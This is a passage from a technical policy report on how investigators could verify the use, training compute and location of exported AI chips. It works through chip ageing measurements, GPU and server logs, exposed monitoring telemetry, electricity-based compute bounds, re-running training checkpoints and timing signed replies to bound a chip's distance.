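*Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that the effect occurs in ordinary use. The team read the start-up memory of 154 microcontroller boards that researchers across France had used for between two and 18 months. They trained models on 107 boards whose hours of use they knew, then estimated the hours of the other 47. The best model's average error was about 24%. It sorted boards quite reliably into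 those with more or less than nine months of use, but was much weaker at placing them in six-month bands.

An examiner with seized chips would rarely have 107 others of the same model with known histories. The booking records were also imperfect, since a researcher could reserve a board and leave it idle.

The same study included seven microcontrollers that had run one program continuously for two years, and the boundary between their used and unused memory was plainly visible. The shared boards had no such boundary because they had run many different programs. A rented GPU is probably more like the shared boards, since data from many jobs passes through its memory, so its imprint may be faint. The examiner would also have to read the memory before start-up software overwrites it, which on a GPU would probably require special firmware from Nvidia.

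### From wear to hours

Even a very good measurement of wear gives a poor estimate of time, because ageing slows down as it goes on. In the usual formula, which *A Physics-Consistent Framework for Semiconductor Device Reliability Including Multiple Degradation Mechanisms* describes as widely reported,

shift = A × tⁿ

where t is the time under stress, A depends on voltage and temperature, and n is a number well below 1. Sobas and Marc found n = 0.24 in their FPGAs, and quote 0.265 for an older model. Williams and colleagues assumed 0.25. But n can vary even within one chip. Bernstein (2026), in *Hidden Order in the Apparent Chaos of Bias Temperature Instability*, reports values of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.36 for three adjacent, nominally identical ring oscillators under the same stress.

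If n is 0.2, near the bottom of that range, doubling a chip's hours multiplies the shift by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so a chip with four years of use has only 15% more wear than one with two. To estimate the hours, the examiner inverts the formula by raising the shift to the power 1/n, here 5. If the measured shift is 5% too high, the estimated time is about 28% too high, because 1.05⁵ is about 1.28.

| n | Extra wear from twice the hours | Error in estimated hours if the shift is 5% too high |
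|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 28% | 15% |

An error of 5% is optimistic, because it means 5% of the shift in the chip's speed, rather than 5% of the speed itself. Sobas and Marc describe their test bench as the most accurate in the field, with a relative accuracy of 0.009% of an oscillator's frequency. For a shift of 0.2%, that is an error of 4.5% of the shift, even if the examiner knows the starting frequency exactly.

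The claim in *Silicon Dating* that 156 hours equals five years also depends on the uncertain value of n. If n were 0.36 and everything else in the formula stayed the same, those 156 hours would represent about 11 months. At 0.19, they would represent almost 30 years. Bernstein's values come from a different kind of chip, so neither figure is a correction, but the difference between them suggests treating "five years" as a label for an amount of stress rather than a calendar age.

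Heat causes a larger error than any of the factors above. All of Sobas and Marc's FPGAs started the same 8,000-hour test, but the most worn oscillators slowed by about 1%, while those run near normal conditions slowed by 0.2%. An examiner who applied the normal-conditions formula to the 1% shift, without knowing the temperature or voltage, would estimate the chip's age at over 700 years. Conditions vary much less between real data centres than they did in that test. But with a time exponent of n = 0.2, a chip that shows 20% more wear because its hall was warmer will seem to have run for two and a half times as long.

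Workload also affects ageing, because it changes both the chip's temperature and how long each transistor spends under stress. Sobas and Marc found that circuits held in one state aged more than circuits that kept switching, because switching gives transistors time to recover. Different parts of a chip can also age at different rates. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) notes that temperature differences of 10 to 15 °C are common across a modern chip and are enough to cause uneven ageing. Its simulations show that this unevenness can lead to timing failures.

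Uneven ageing might help an examiner learn something about the type of work a chip did, as well as the amount. In the particle accelerator, the areas of the FPGAs that wore most were those that handled constant traffic to external memory and those that did most of the computing. A similar map of a GPU might show whether its arithmetic units had been used more heavily than the rest of the chip. Testing this would require enrolled chips with known workloads.

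An ageing rate borrowed from another kind of chip could be badly wrong. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) models the CPUs in servers that run AI models, which is about the closest this research comes to an AI data centre. It relies on an earlier worst-case figure of a 30% loss of speed over ten years. Sobas and Marc's result near normal conditions, extended to ten years with their own value of n, gives a loss of about 0.4%. The two figures cover different chips and conditions, and an examiner with a worn GPU would have no good way to choose between them.

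Chips partly recover from wear while unpowered. Williams and colleagues left their aged chips unpowered for six weeks, after which accuracy fell by about 7%. They cite earlier work in which nearly all the recovery happened within the first day. A chip stored for months should therefore still show most of its wear, but it will look somewhat less used than when it was unplugged. For a fair comparison, the examiner should let reference chips rest too.

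### Why most flagged chips may be unused

Suppose an importer holds 1,000 chips and says that all are new, but 100 of them have been heavily used. Suppose also that a test correctly classifies 84.1% of both used and unused chips, which is a generous assumption because nobody has shown such accuracy on a GPU. The test would flag 84 of the used chips and 143 (15.9%) of the 900 unused ones. Only 84 of the 227 flagged chips, or 37%, would be used.

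| Share of the lot that is used | Share of flagged chips that are really used |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 84% |

The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.841 / 0.159, or about 5.3, which is useful but would not be enough to justify seizing a particular chip. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because many of the errors come from unused chips that left the factory with an unusual balance of 0s and 1s, and those chips would be flagged again. If a built-in sensor were right 99% of the time, 92% of the chips it flagged in the same lot would really have been used.

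The evidence about the whole lot is much stronger than the evidence about any one chip. If all 1,000 chips were unused, the examiner would expect about 159 flags, give or take 12. A count of 227 would be very unlikely by chance, so it would be good evidence that the importer's statement was false, even though the examiner couldn't confidently identify which chips were used.

This depends on knowing the false-alarm rate. If the true rate for that model were 23% rather than 15.9%, a completely unused lot would produce about 230 flags. Williams and colleagues estimated the spread from 18 new chips, too few to rule out an error of that size. Before using such a test, investigators would need to run it on hundreds of unused GPUs from several production batches.

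### Marks on the package and board

A laboratory can also look for physical signs that somebody has handled or altered a chip, using methods such as X-ray and infrared imaging, electron microscopy and analysis of the package material. These methods are good at exposing fakes, such as a cheap chip with a new label, because the materials or internal structure will be wrong. A recycled chip is genuine, so it can pass these checks. The more effective laboratory tests often destroy the chip, so investigators are unlikely to want to use them on a large sample of GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

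Simple external electrical tests do no better. Williams and colleagues cite a correct classification rate of 19.2% for the best non-destructive test of this kind on recycled microcontrollers. The test measures properties such as maximum speed and minimum operating voltage, which vary too much between new chips.

The parts around the chip may wear out first. Sobas and Marc tested nine circuit boards, and three stopped working, two after about 2,000 hours at 100 °C or more. The researchers suspected a failed component on the board, and none of the oscillators had failed outright. Worn connectors, reworked solder joints or a clogged heat sink might show that a GPU had been busy or that a technician had removed it. But without data on how quickly such marks build up on AI servers, an examiner should treat them as a reason to ask questions rather than as a measure of hours used.

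A chip and its board can also show different amounts of wear. If a repair moves a GPU package to another board, an old chip may end up on a board that has hardly run. An examiner who finds a heavily aged chip on a board that looks nearly new has a reason to compare the chip's identifiers with the board's.

### Use without a place or a name

Wear is most useful for testing a specific claim about use. The easiest claim to refute is that a chip has never run, particularly if it has run hard for months. Williams and colleagues found that over 60% of the five-year change in their chips' scores appeared within the first 4.6 months. They put the minimum detectable use at about one month, so shorter undeclared use would probably go undetected.

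Claims about the amount of use are harder to check unless someone measured the chips beforehand. Suppose inspectors measured all 1,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur in March, and the operator says that 800 then ran in the declared hall while 200 went into storage. A year later, the stored chips should show almost no further wear. If they have aged as much as the other 800, the storage claim is false. Inspectors can make this comparison without knowing exactly how many hours the chips ran. It also avoids most of the temperature problem, because the 800 chips show how much wear a year's work in that climate causes.

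The comparison would still not reveal where the 200 chips had been. A transistor's wear depends on voltage, heat and switching, which can be identical in Johor and Shenzhen. The comparison would not reveal ownership either, since a chip ages the same way if its buyer rents it out. Heavy wear alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that a chip was in China.

One possible exception is the imprint that data leaves in memory cells when it stays there for a long time. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered secret keys from SRAM in this way. If a distinctive value sat in a GPU's memory for years, its imprint might in principle link the chip to whoever put it there. But GPU memory contents change constantly, and recovering such a value from a worn H100 would be a research project rather than an inspection method.

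## Operating data, electricity and training records

Examiners can only infer wear from small changes in a chip's speed, but GPUs and servers also count and log some events directly. A monitoring system outside the server may have stored the GPU's utilisation and power draw, and the electricity supplier has the site's meter readings. A company that trained a model on the GPU may have saved copies of the model during training. These records exist mostly for operations and billing, so they differ a lot in how long they last and who can erase them.

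### What the GPU and the server remember

Every Nvidia data-centre GPU stores configuration and state data in a small permanent memory on its board, called the InfoROM. Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi describes two sets of memory-error counts. The "volatile" counts return to zero whenever the driver, the software that controls the GPU, reloads. The "aggregate" counts remain when the power is off and serve as lifetime totals, but an administrator can reset them too.

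The record of replaced memory rows is harder to remove. The GPU needs it after every restart to avoid the damaged rows, and Nvidia offers no ordinary command for undoing a replacement. The number of replaced rows should only rise, so inspectors can usefully compare it between two inspections. If a GPU near Kuala Lumpur had five replaced rows in March and three in September, the inspectors would have reason to suspect a different board or a tampered record, even if the label matched.

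An examiner can infer little about a GPU's hours of use from its count of replaced memory rows. Memory errors occur when a GPU is powered, so several replaced rows cast doubt on a claim that it has never run, though factory testing might have caused some of the replacements. A count of zero is weak evidence that a GPU is unused, because a healthy one can run for years without a replacement. nvidia-smi gives only the total, so an examiner can't tell when the damage occurred.

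Firmware can show that a GPU was powered up after a certain date. If a GPU contains firmware that Nvidia released in June 2026, someone must have updated it since then, which would contradict a claim that it had been in a sealed crate since 2025. Old firmware is only weak evidence for such a claim, because many operators rarely update their firmware.

The GPU also keeps a running total of the energy it uses, but the total resets to zero when the driver reloads. If it persisted, it would be excellent evidence of past work.

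Other records stay with the server. When a GPU reports a fault, Nvidia's driver writes an error code and the time to the operating system's log, often with the GPU's UUID. If the owner later sells the GPU, that log may still show that it once ran in the server, so an investigator who finds a GPU in Shenzhen could use the log of an old server in Kuala Lumpur to learn that the GPU had been there.

Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that handles power, firmware and remote access independently of the main operating system (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). IPMI, a common standard for these controllers, requires an event log that survives loss of power and can record power failures, overheating and hardware faults. An administrator can clear the log, but the standard defines an entry that records the clearing.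 Some makers record more, such as Dell, whose controllers have a lifecycle log that covers firmware updates and replaced parts.

Outsiders may also be able to alter these logs. The Israeli security firm Lava found 36,872 controllers reachable from the internet, and Mitchell reports that nearly 25,000 of them disclosed data derived from passwords without requiring a login. A copy the controller sent to another company's system at the time is therefore better evidence than a log read from the controller two years later.

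Drives keep some of the most durable counts. Under the NVMe standard, which most modern server drives follow, a drive reports its lifetime power-on hours, power cycles and amount of data written, and keeps these totals when the power is off. If a server's owner says it spent the past two years (17,520 hours) in storage, but its two-year-old drives each report 15,000 power-on hours, the owner needs to explain the discrepancy. The drives might have come from another machine, so the examiner should compare their serial numbers with the server's original parts list. The standard also lets a drive leave out time in some low-power states, so the true figure could be higher.

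| Record | Survives without power? | Can an administrator clear it? | What it travels with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors since the driver loaded | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Lifetime memory errors | Yes | Yes | GPU board |
| Replaced memory rows | Yes | Not with an ordinary command | GPU board |
| Energy used since the driver loaded | No | Yes, by reloading the driver | Nothing |
| GPU firmware version | Yes | An update replaces it | GPU board |
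| GPU error codes in the system log | Yes, until the system deletes old entries | Yes | Server's drive |
| Management controller's event log | Yes | Yes, though this may leave an entry | Server |
| Drive's power-on hours | Yes | The standard has no command for it | Drive |

If a repair shop has moved a GPU package to another board, that board's InfoROM will still describe the board's previous package. An examiner should therefore check that the board serial and UUID belong together before relying on any counter.

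### What Lava saw from outside

Operators usually collect telemetry with software that queries each GPU every few seconds or minutes. One widely used program, Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, publishes each GPU's model, UUID, temperature, utilisation, memory use, power draw and errors in a form other monitoring systems can read. Operators have a commercial reason to watch these numbers. According to Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025), one slow worker can cut a whole training job's throughput by more than 10%.

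The exporter supplies only current readings, so a history exists only if another system saves them. Prometheus, the usual choice, keeps data for 15 days by default, so an operator who wants a longer history has to change that setting or copy the data elsewhere. An honest operator may therefore no longer have last year's utilisation data when investigators ask for it. Downing reports, however, that Nvidia now requires South-east Asian providers to use its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, if they want to become its cloud partners.

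The exporter is meant for internal use, but many operators leave it open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), Lava scanned four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 exposed servers, none of which required a password. The servers reported over 12,000 different GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

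On 22 October 2026, Lava published a closer look at China. It had identified 4,724 Nvidia GPUs on monitoring endpoints whose internet addresses appeared to be in China, The Vanguard USA reports. These included 32 B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips and enough to fill four ordinary eight-GPU servers. Including the B300s, 374 of the GPUs were Blackwells, of four models. About 86% of the Blackwells were in groups of eight, which suggests compute servers rather than desktop machines. Another 1,156 GPUs were RTX 4090 gaming cards, many of which could have entered China before the United States restricted them in 2023.

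The October count of 4,724 doesn't match the spring scans, in which Lava located only 1,967 GPUs in China, slightly fewer than in Romania. The October count must cover a different period or set of servers, so the difference isn't evidence of growth.

Lava cautioned that an internet address is not definitive evidence of location, because a proxy, VPN or tunnel can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. It also said the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred."

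Both caveats matter for the 32 B300s. In *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, Liu linked the monitoring systems to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava's post did not name. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* went further and placed the chips in the carrier's own server racks. The evidence doesn't support that, because a carrier provides addresses to its customers and the GPUs could belong to any of them. Lava found a similar situation in the American part of its sample, where the largest group of exposed servers was on the network of Voltage Park, a cloud provider. Voltage Park told Lava that its customers had set up all the exposed DCGM exporters.

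Still, investigators have more than an address. Each endpoint published a UUID, and Nvidia may be able to match the 32 UUIDs to board serial numbers and first buyers. Some servers also exposed a second program, Node Exporter, which disclosed machine and network details. In one case Lava could identify the server model, operating system, firmware and an active network port. If the same UUID later appears behind an address in another country, somebody has probably moved the GPU or changed its connection. However, these numbers are only what software reported, without the signature that an attestation carries.

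Nvidia did not deny the findings. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and the media had found insignificant diversion, "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson argued that the report showed smuggling was a "nonfactor", given the tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries.

Neither Lava's sample nor Nvidia's percentage is a good estimate of how many chips have been diverted. Nvidia is right that 32 chips are a tiny number, but Lava could see only servers whose operators had left monitoring open, so a smuggler with ordinary security would not appear in its sample. The court cases, similarly, cover only diversion that prosecutors found. The spokesperson didn't make clear what the half of one per cent was a share of. If it was a share of all those GPUs, and there are 20 million of them, it would be 100,000 chips. That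 is close to the number Chinese planners wanted for the western data centres in 2025, and far above the thousands that worry Baker and colleagues.

The telemetry is also weak evidence of use. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when scanned, but a single reading doesn't show whether a GPU is idle all year or only between jobs. Gaps in a server's history are ambiguous too, because outsiders could crash the exporter through a flaw that has since been fixed.

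### What the electricity meter can bound

An electricity supplier usually keeps meter readings for longer than an operator keeps telemetry, and has no part in the operator's export compliance. The readings limit how much computing a site can have done:

operations = (energy / power per GPU) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Energy is in kilowatt-hours, power in kilowatts, and peak speed in operations per second. The first part of the formula gives GPU-hours, and 3,600 converts hours to seconds.

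Suppose a data centre used 10 million kilowatt-hours (10 gigawatt-hours) of electricity in a year. An H100 can draw 0.7 kW by itself, but the server's processors, network and cooling also use power. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per GPU, and cooling brings that to roughly 1.4 kW. At that rate, 10 million kilowatt-hours would power about 7.1 million GPU-hours.

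An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Real training jobs achieve less because the GPUs wait for data and for each other. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of the H100's peak speed when training Llama 3 405B. At 40%, the data centre could have performed about 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than that.

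| Assumptions | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.4 kW, 40% utilisation | 7.1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, at 20% utilisation | 7.1 million | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, at 1.0 kW per GPU | 10 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| The same as the first row, in an 8-bit format at twice the speed | 7.1 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| B200s at 2.0 kW and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ a second, 40% utilisation | 5.0 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
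| H100s at 1.0 kW, always at their full 8-bit speed | 10 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |

The last row is unrealistic, because GPUs at full speed would draw more power than that. But a verifier who wants a safe ceiling has to start with generous assumptions and tighten them with evidence. Inspecting the hardware helps, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour. An operator who declares H100s but installs B200s could do about 60% more work with the same amount of electricity. The ceiling also depends on metering every power source, including on-site generators.

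A site can do far less computing than its electricity use would allow, because idle servers, lights, storage and machines without GPUs also draw power. Meter readings also don't show how the electricity was used. The same 10 GWh could go to training one large model, answering customers' questions, running weather simulations or cooling a half-empty hall.

In testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cites DeepSeek's statement that it trained its V3 model in 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 1.4 kW per GPU the run would have used 3.9 GWh, or 39% of the example site's electricity.

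DeepSeek's published figures also allow a check on the assumed utilisation. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That computation, spread over 2,788,000 GPU-hours, averages about 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak, so the declared hours are plausible for a model of that size. The check can't confirm that DeepSeek used those chips or that it declared every run. DeepSeek said the figure left out its earlier research and experiments.

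Frequent meter readings can also help establish location. The 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur would draw about 1.1 megawatts at full power, or 9.8 GWh over a year. If hourly readings for the six months between the two inspections never fell below 1.1 megawatts, something at the site was drawing as much power as the 800 chips would. If the readings fell to almost nothing from May to July, the chips weren't working there in those months, even if they were on the equipment list, though they could still have been in the racks with the power off.

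How a site's power use changes over time may indicate what kind of work its chips are doing. A large training job tends to keep thousands of GPUs busy together for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls through the day. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from power use when a state is trying to hide the work. They consider it more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labeled examples of the site's workloads.

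### Re-running part of a training run

To find out what the chips were computing, a verifier needs records of the computation itself. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check the training of large models without watching it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. If copies of the weights were saved at different points, a verifier can repeat the steps between two copies and check whether the result matches the later one.

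Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the training data, the settings, the code and enough saved weights to repeat the run.
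3. Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of chips.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce matching weights and a transcript that explains how they came about.
5. The verifier re-runs parts of the transcript on trusted computers and compares the results.

The hash links the transcript to the hardware. A developer might keep a perfect transcript of one permitted run and leave out a forbidden one, but a chip used in the forbidden run could hold a hash that inspectors can't match to the transcript. Shavit also called for monitoring the chip supply chain, since inspectors can't use the scheme to check chips they don't know exist.

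Re-running a small part of a training run can be enough to expose a largely invented history, because the developer can't know in advance which part the verifier will choose. Suppose a transcript divides a run into 1,000 segments, 50 of them false, and the verifier picks 60 at random. The chance of picking at least one false segment is about 96%. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, re-running 60 segments would take about 167,000 GPU-hours, or $335,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Allen uses. The same check would probably miss one short undeclared change, because if only one of the 1,000 segments were false, the chance of picking it would be 6%.

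The comparison in step 5 is difficult because an honest re-run may give slightly different weights. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add them can vary. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), on which Shavit built, allows for this by accepting weights within a set distance of the saved ones. That tolerance leaves room for cheating, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed that false records could pass such checks.

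In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) later reproduced training exactly across three Nvidia GPU models. They trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and recorded some of the rounding decisions. But their largest model had 117 million parameters, while Llama 3 405B has about 3,500 times as many, and the method requires the developer to prepare for verification before training starts.

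*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to test whether a training transcript lists the data actually used, without repeating the training. A model tends to do unusually well, for a while, on data it has just seen. If the transcript states that a batch came shortly before a snapshot of the model, the snapshot should therefore do unusually well on that batch. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that set the order of the data, which leaves less freedom to invent a history afterwards.

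The re-running also has to happen on computers that both sides trust not to leak the model or fake the result. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They suggest that a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, and they think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. The processor would record only what happened after it was installed.

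### When the snapshots are missing

No AI chip now on sale is known to store the hashes that Shavit proposed, so a verifier checking past training has to rely on what the developer chose to save. Developers save copies of the weights, mainly to resume training after a failure, but they have good reason to delete most of these copies later because they are so large. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training makes each save several times larger.

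If a few copies are missing from the middle, the verifier can re-run the training from the last copy before the gap to the first one after it. This works only if the data, their order and the code survive. It also takes more computation than testing a sample of segments, because each step depends on the one before and the verifier has to re-run the whole gap. In the V3-sized example, re-running a gap of 100 segments would take about 280,000 GPU-hours.

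If only the finished model survives, a complete re-run would take about as much computing as the original training. It takes less computing to estimate the number of operations from the model's size and the declared amount of data, as with DeepSeek-V3. The size is easy to check if the developer has published the weights, but the amount of data is the developer's own claim. The test of recently seen data could still provide some evidence about the last part of training.

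A finished model might also carry traces of the hardware it was trained on. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes research that found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the method is sound, it could help disprove a developer's claim to have used only older chips. It wouldn't show that the Blackwell chips were in China, since Chinese companies can rent them abroad.

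Without hashes from the chips, even a complete and honest transcript doesn't show which chips did the work. Job logs that list UUIDs can link the transcript to particular chips, but they usually come from the same developer. The transcript also can't show that there were no other runs. To check for these, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and both then see whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation.

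The 800 chips near Kuala Lumpur could have worked for at most 7.0 million chip-hours in a year. If the verifier confirms a training run of 2.8 million hours by re-running parts of it, customers confirm 2.6 million hours of rentals, and saved telemetry shows 0.6 million idle hours, then 1.0 million hours remain unexplained. At 40% utilisation, the chips would do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, a seventh of the EU rule's threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier doesn't know what the chips did in those hours, but can be fairly confident that they didn't train a model above that threshold by themselves.

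The site's unexplained hours could have contributed to a large training run spread over several data centres, which developers are getting better at doing. Seven sites with as many unexplained hours would together reach 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites. They also suggest limiting the speed of the connections in and out of a group of chips, for example 128, so that the group could answer users' questions but not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. A verifier could then leave that group's unexplained hours out of the total, provided the limit had been in place the whole time.

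## Timing a chip's replies to bound its location

A verifier can roughly locate a chip by timing its signed reply to a question. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within a few milliseconds must be fairly close to the computer that sent the question. An electricity meter can't locate a particular chip this way, because although its address is known, its readings don't identify the chips that draw the power.

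*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using reply times to enforce export controls. Brass and Aarne also considered GPS, but GPS signals often can't reach a chip inside a data centre, and the verifier would have to trust the position the chip reported.

### How a check works

The verifier needs at least one landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that times a chip's replies. A check goes as follows:

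1. The landmark server generates a new random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The computer that houses the chip passes the challenge on to it.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark server stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it against the chip's public key.
5. The landmark server repeats the exchange several times and keeps the shortest time.
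6. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could have been.

As in attestation, the challenge has to be new each time. The landmark server records when it sends the challenge and when the reply arrives, so the check doesn't depend on the chip's clock. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only delay a reply.

A later proposal without named authors, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements per landmark. It notes that most GPUs can't run the exchange by themselves, so the computer's main processor has to handle the connection. The GPU must still produce the signature, because otherwise the timing would measure the distance to a processor that might be somewhere other than the GPU.

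Brass and Aarne think the security modules in current Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support location checks with only a firmware update.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The greatest possible distance is

d = v(T − p)/2

where v is the signal's speed, T is the round-trip time and p is the time the chip takes to produce its signature. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

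Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for at most 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. The fibre figure is more realistic because long-distance internet traffic mostly uses fibre, but the vacuum figure is a safer limit because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

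Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur challenges one of the 800 chips near the city. The shortest reply takes 14 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 10 milliseconds to sign it. That leaves at most 4 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip is at most 400 km away if the signal travels at fibre speed, or 600 km away if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The nearest undisputed Chinese territory is the south coast of Hainan, about 1,880 km from Kuala Lumpur. China's outposts on disputed reefs in the South China Sea are closer, at roughly 1,400 km, but are an unlikely place for a data centre. Both limits are far below 1,880 km, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Singapore, about 300 km away. Excluding Hainan requires a round-trip travel time under 18.8 milliseconds at fibre speed or 12.5 at vacuum speed.

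| Round trip minus signing time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does this exclude Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fibre speed |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | 30,000 km | No, and it excludes nowhere else on Earth |

The verifier also has to know the chip's shortest possible signing time. If the chip can sign in 5 milliseconds rather than 10, the fibre limit in the example should be 900 km instead of 400 km. The most cautious choice is to subtract no signing time, as in the simpler formula that Brass and Aarne use. The 14-millisecond reply then gives limits of 1,400 km in fibre and 2,100 km in a vacuum, and the vacuum limit no longer excludes Hainan. A fast, well-measured signing process would therefore make the check much more useful.

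Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with real internet timings. In one example, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which they consider enough to make a location in China implausible. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would probably remove the doubt. In the other example, the chip is in Shanghai and its reply takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, a circle wide enough to include Tokyo as well.

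### Timing a fingerprint

Fingerprints from manufacturing variation could in principle replace the signature, but the version Tee and Happel tested on H200s takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. That makes p in the formula about 2,900 milliseconds, so a 1% variation in p is 29 milliseconds. This changes the distance limit by about 2,900 km in fibre or 4,350 km in a vacuum, both more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan.

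An error of this size can make the calculated travel time negative, which is impossible. Suppose a chip in Hainan is expected to take 2,900 milliseconds to finish the computation but finishes 1% faster. Its reply reaches Kuala Lumpur after about 2,890 milliseconds, including 18.8 for travel. When the verifier subtracts the expected 2,900, the travel time comes out at about −10 milliseconds.

The verifier could avoid this by subtracting only the fastest run time possible for that model. But most chips would take a little longer, so many in Malaysia would seem too slow for the check to rule out China. To keep the error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know each run time to within a millisecond, or about 0.03%.

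A verifier could time a short signed reply and use the fingerprint only to confirm the chip's identity. The location evidence would then depend on the chip's key again, so the fingerprint wouldn't help much if someone had compromised the key.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A reply can be slow for many reasons other than distance. Internet traffic follows the connections and commercial arrangements between networks, which can send it on long detours. Brass and Aarne describe data travelling 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, compared with about 7,500 km in a straight line. They also report that the average round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away.

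A fast reply can therefore rule out distant places, but a slow one could come from nearby or far away. If a chip near Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to reply, not counting signing time, the speed of light in fibre only limits it to within 3,000 km of the landmark. That timing fits a chip in Hainan, or one across the street from the landmark on a badly routed connection.

Based on some experiments with real timings, Brass and Aarne suspect that more than half of correctly located chips might fail a check that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in China would also fail. If exactly half of the correctly located chips fail, a slow reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2. It would raise a 5% suspicion of diversion to about 10%, which justifies another measurement but not an accusation.

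A change in a chip's usual reply time can indicate that the chip has moved. If a chip replies in 4 milliseconds every day for a year and then starts taking 40, either it has moved or its connection has changed. If the operator says the site changed network providers, the verifier can check whether other machines there slowed down on the same day.

### Where the landmarks go

One nearby landmark can be enough to exclude China. Locating a chip within Malaysia would take several, because each landmark only places the chip somewhere inside a circle around it, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The unsigned proposal cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. Both regions have dense internet connections, so these results may not hold in South-east Asia.

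Such precision usually requires calibration. The landmarks measure how long signals take to travel between them and use the results to fit a curve that converts delay into distance. The proposal recommends a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements. This normally gives a tighter estimate than the speed of light because it reflects how slow local traffic is, but about one measurement in 20 will fall outside it. An investigator who wants to state that a chip cannot have been in China should therefore use the speed-of-light limit.

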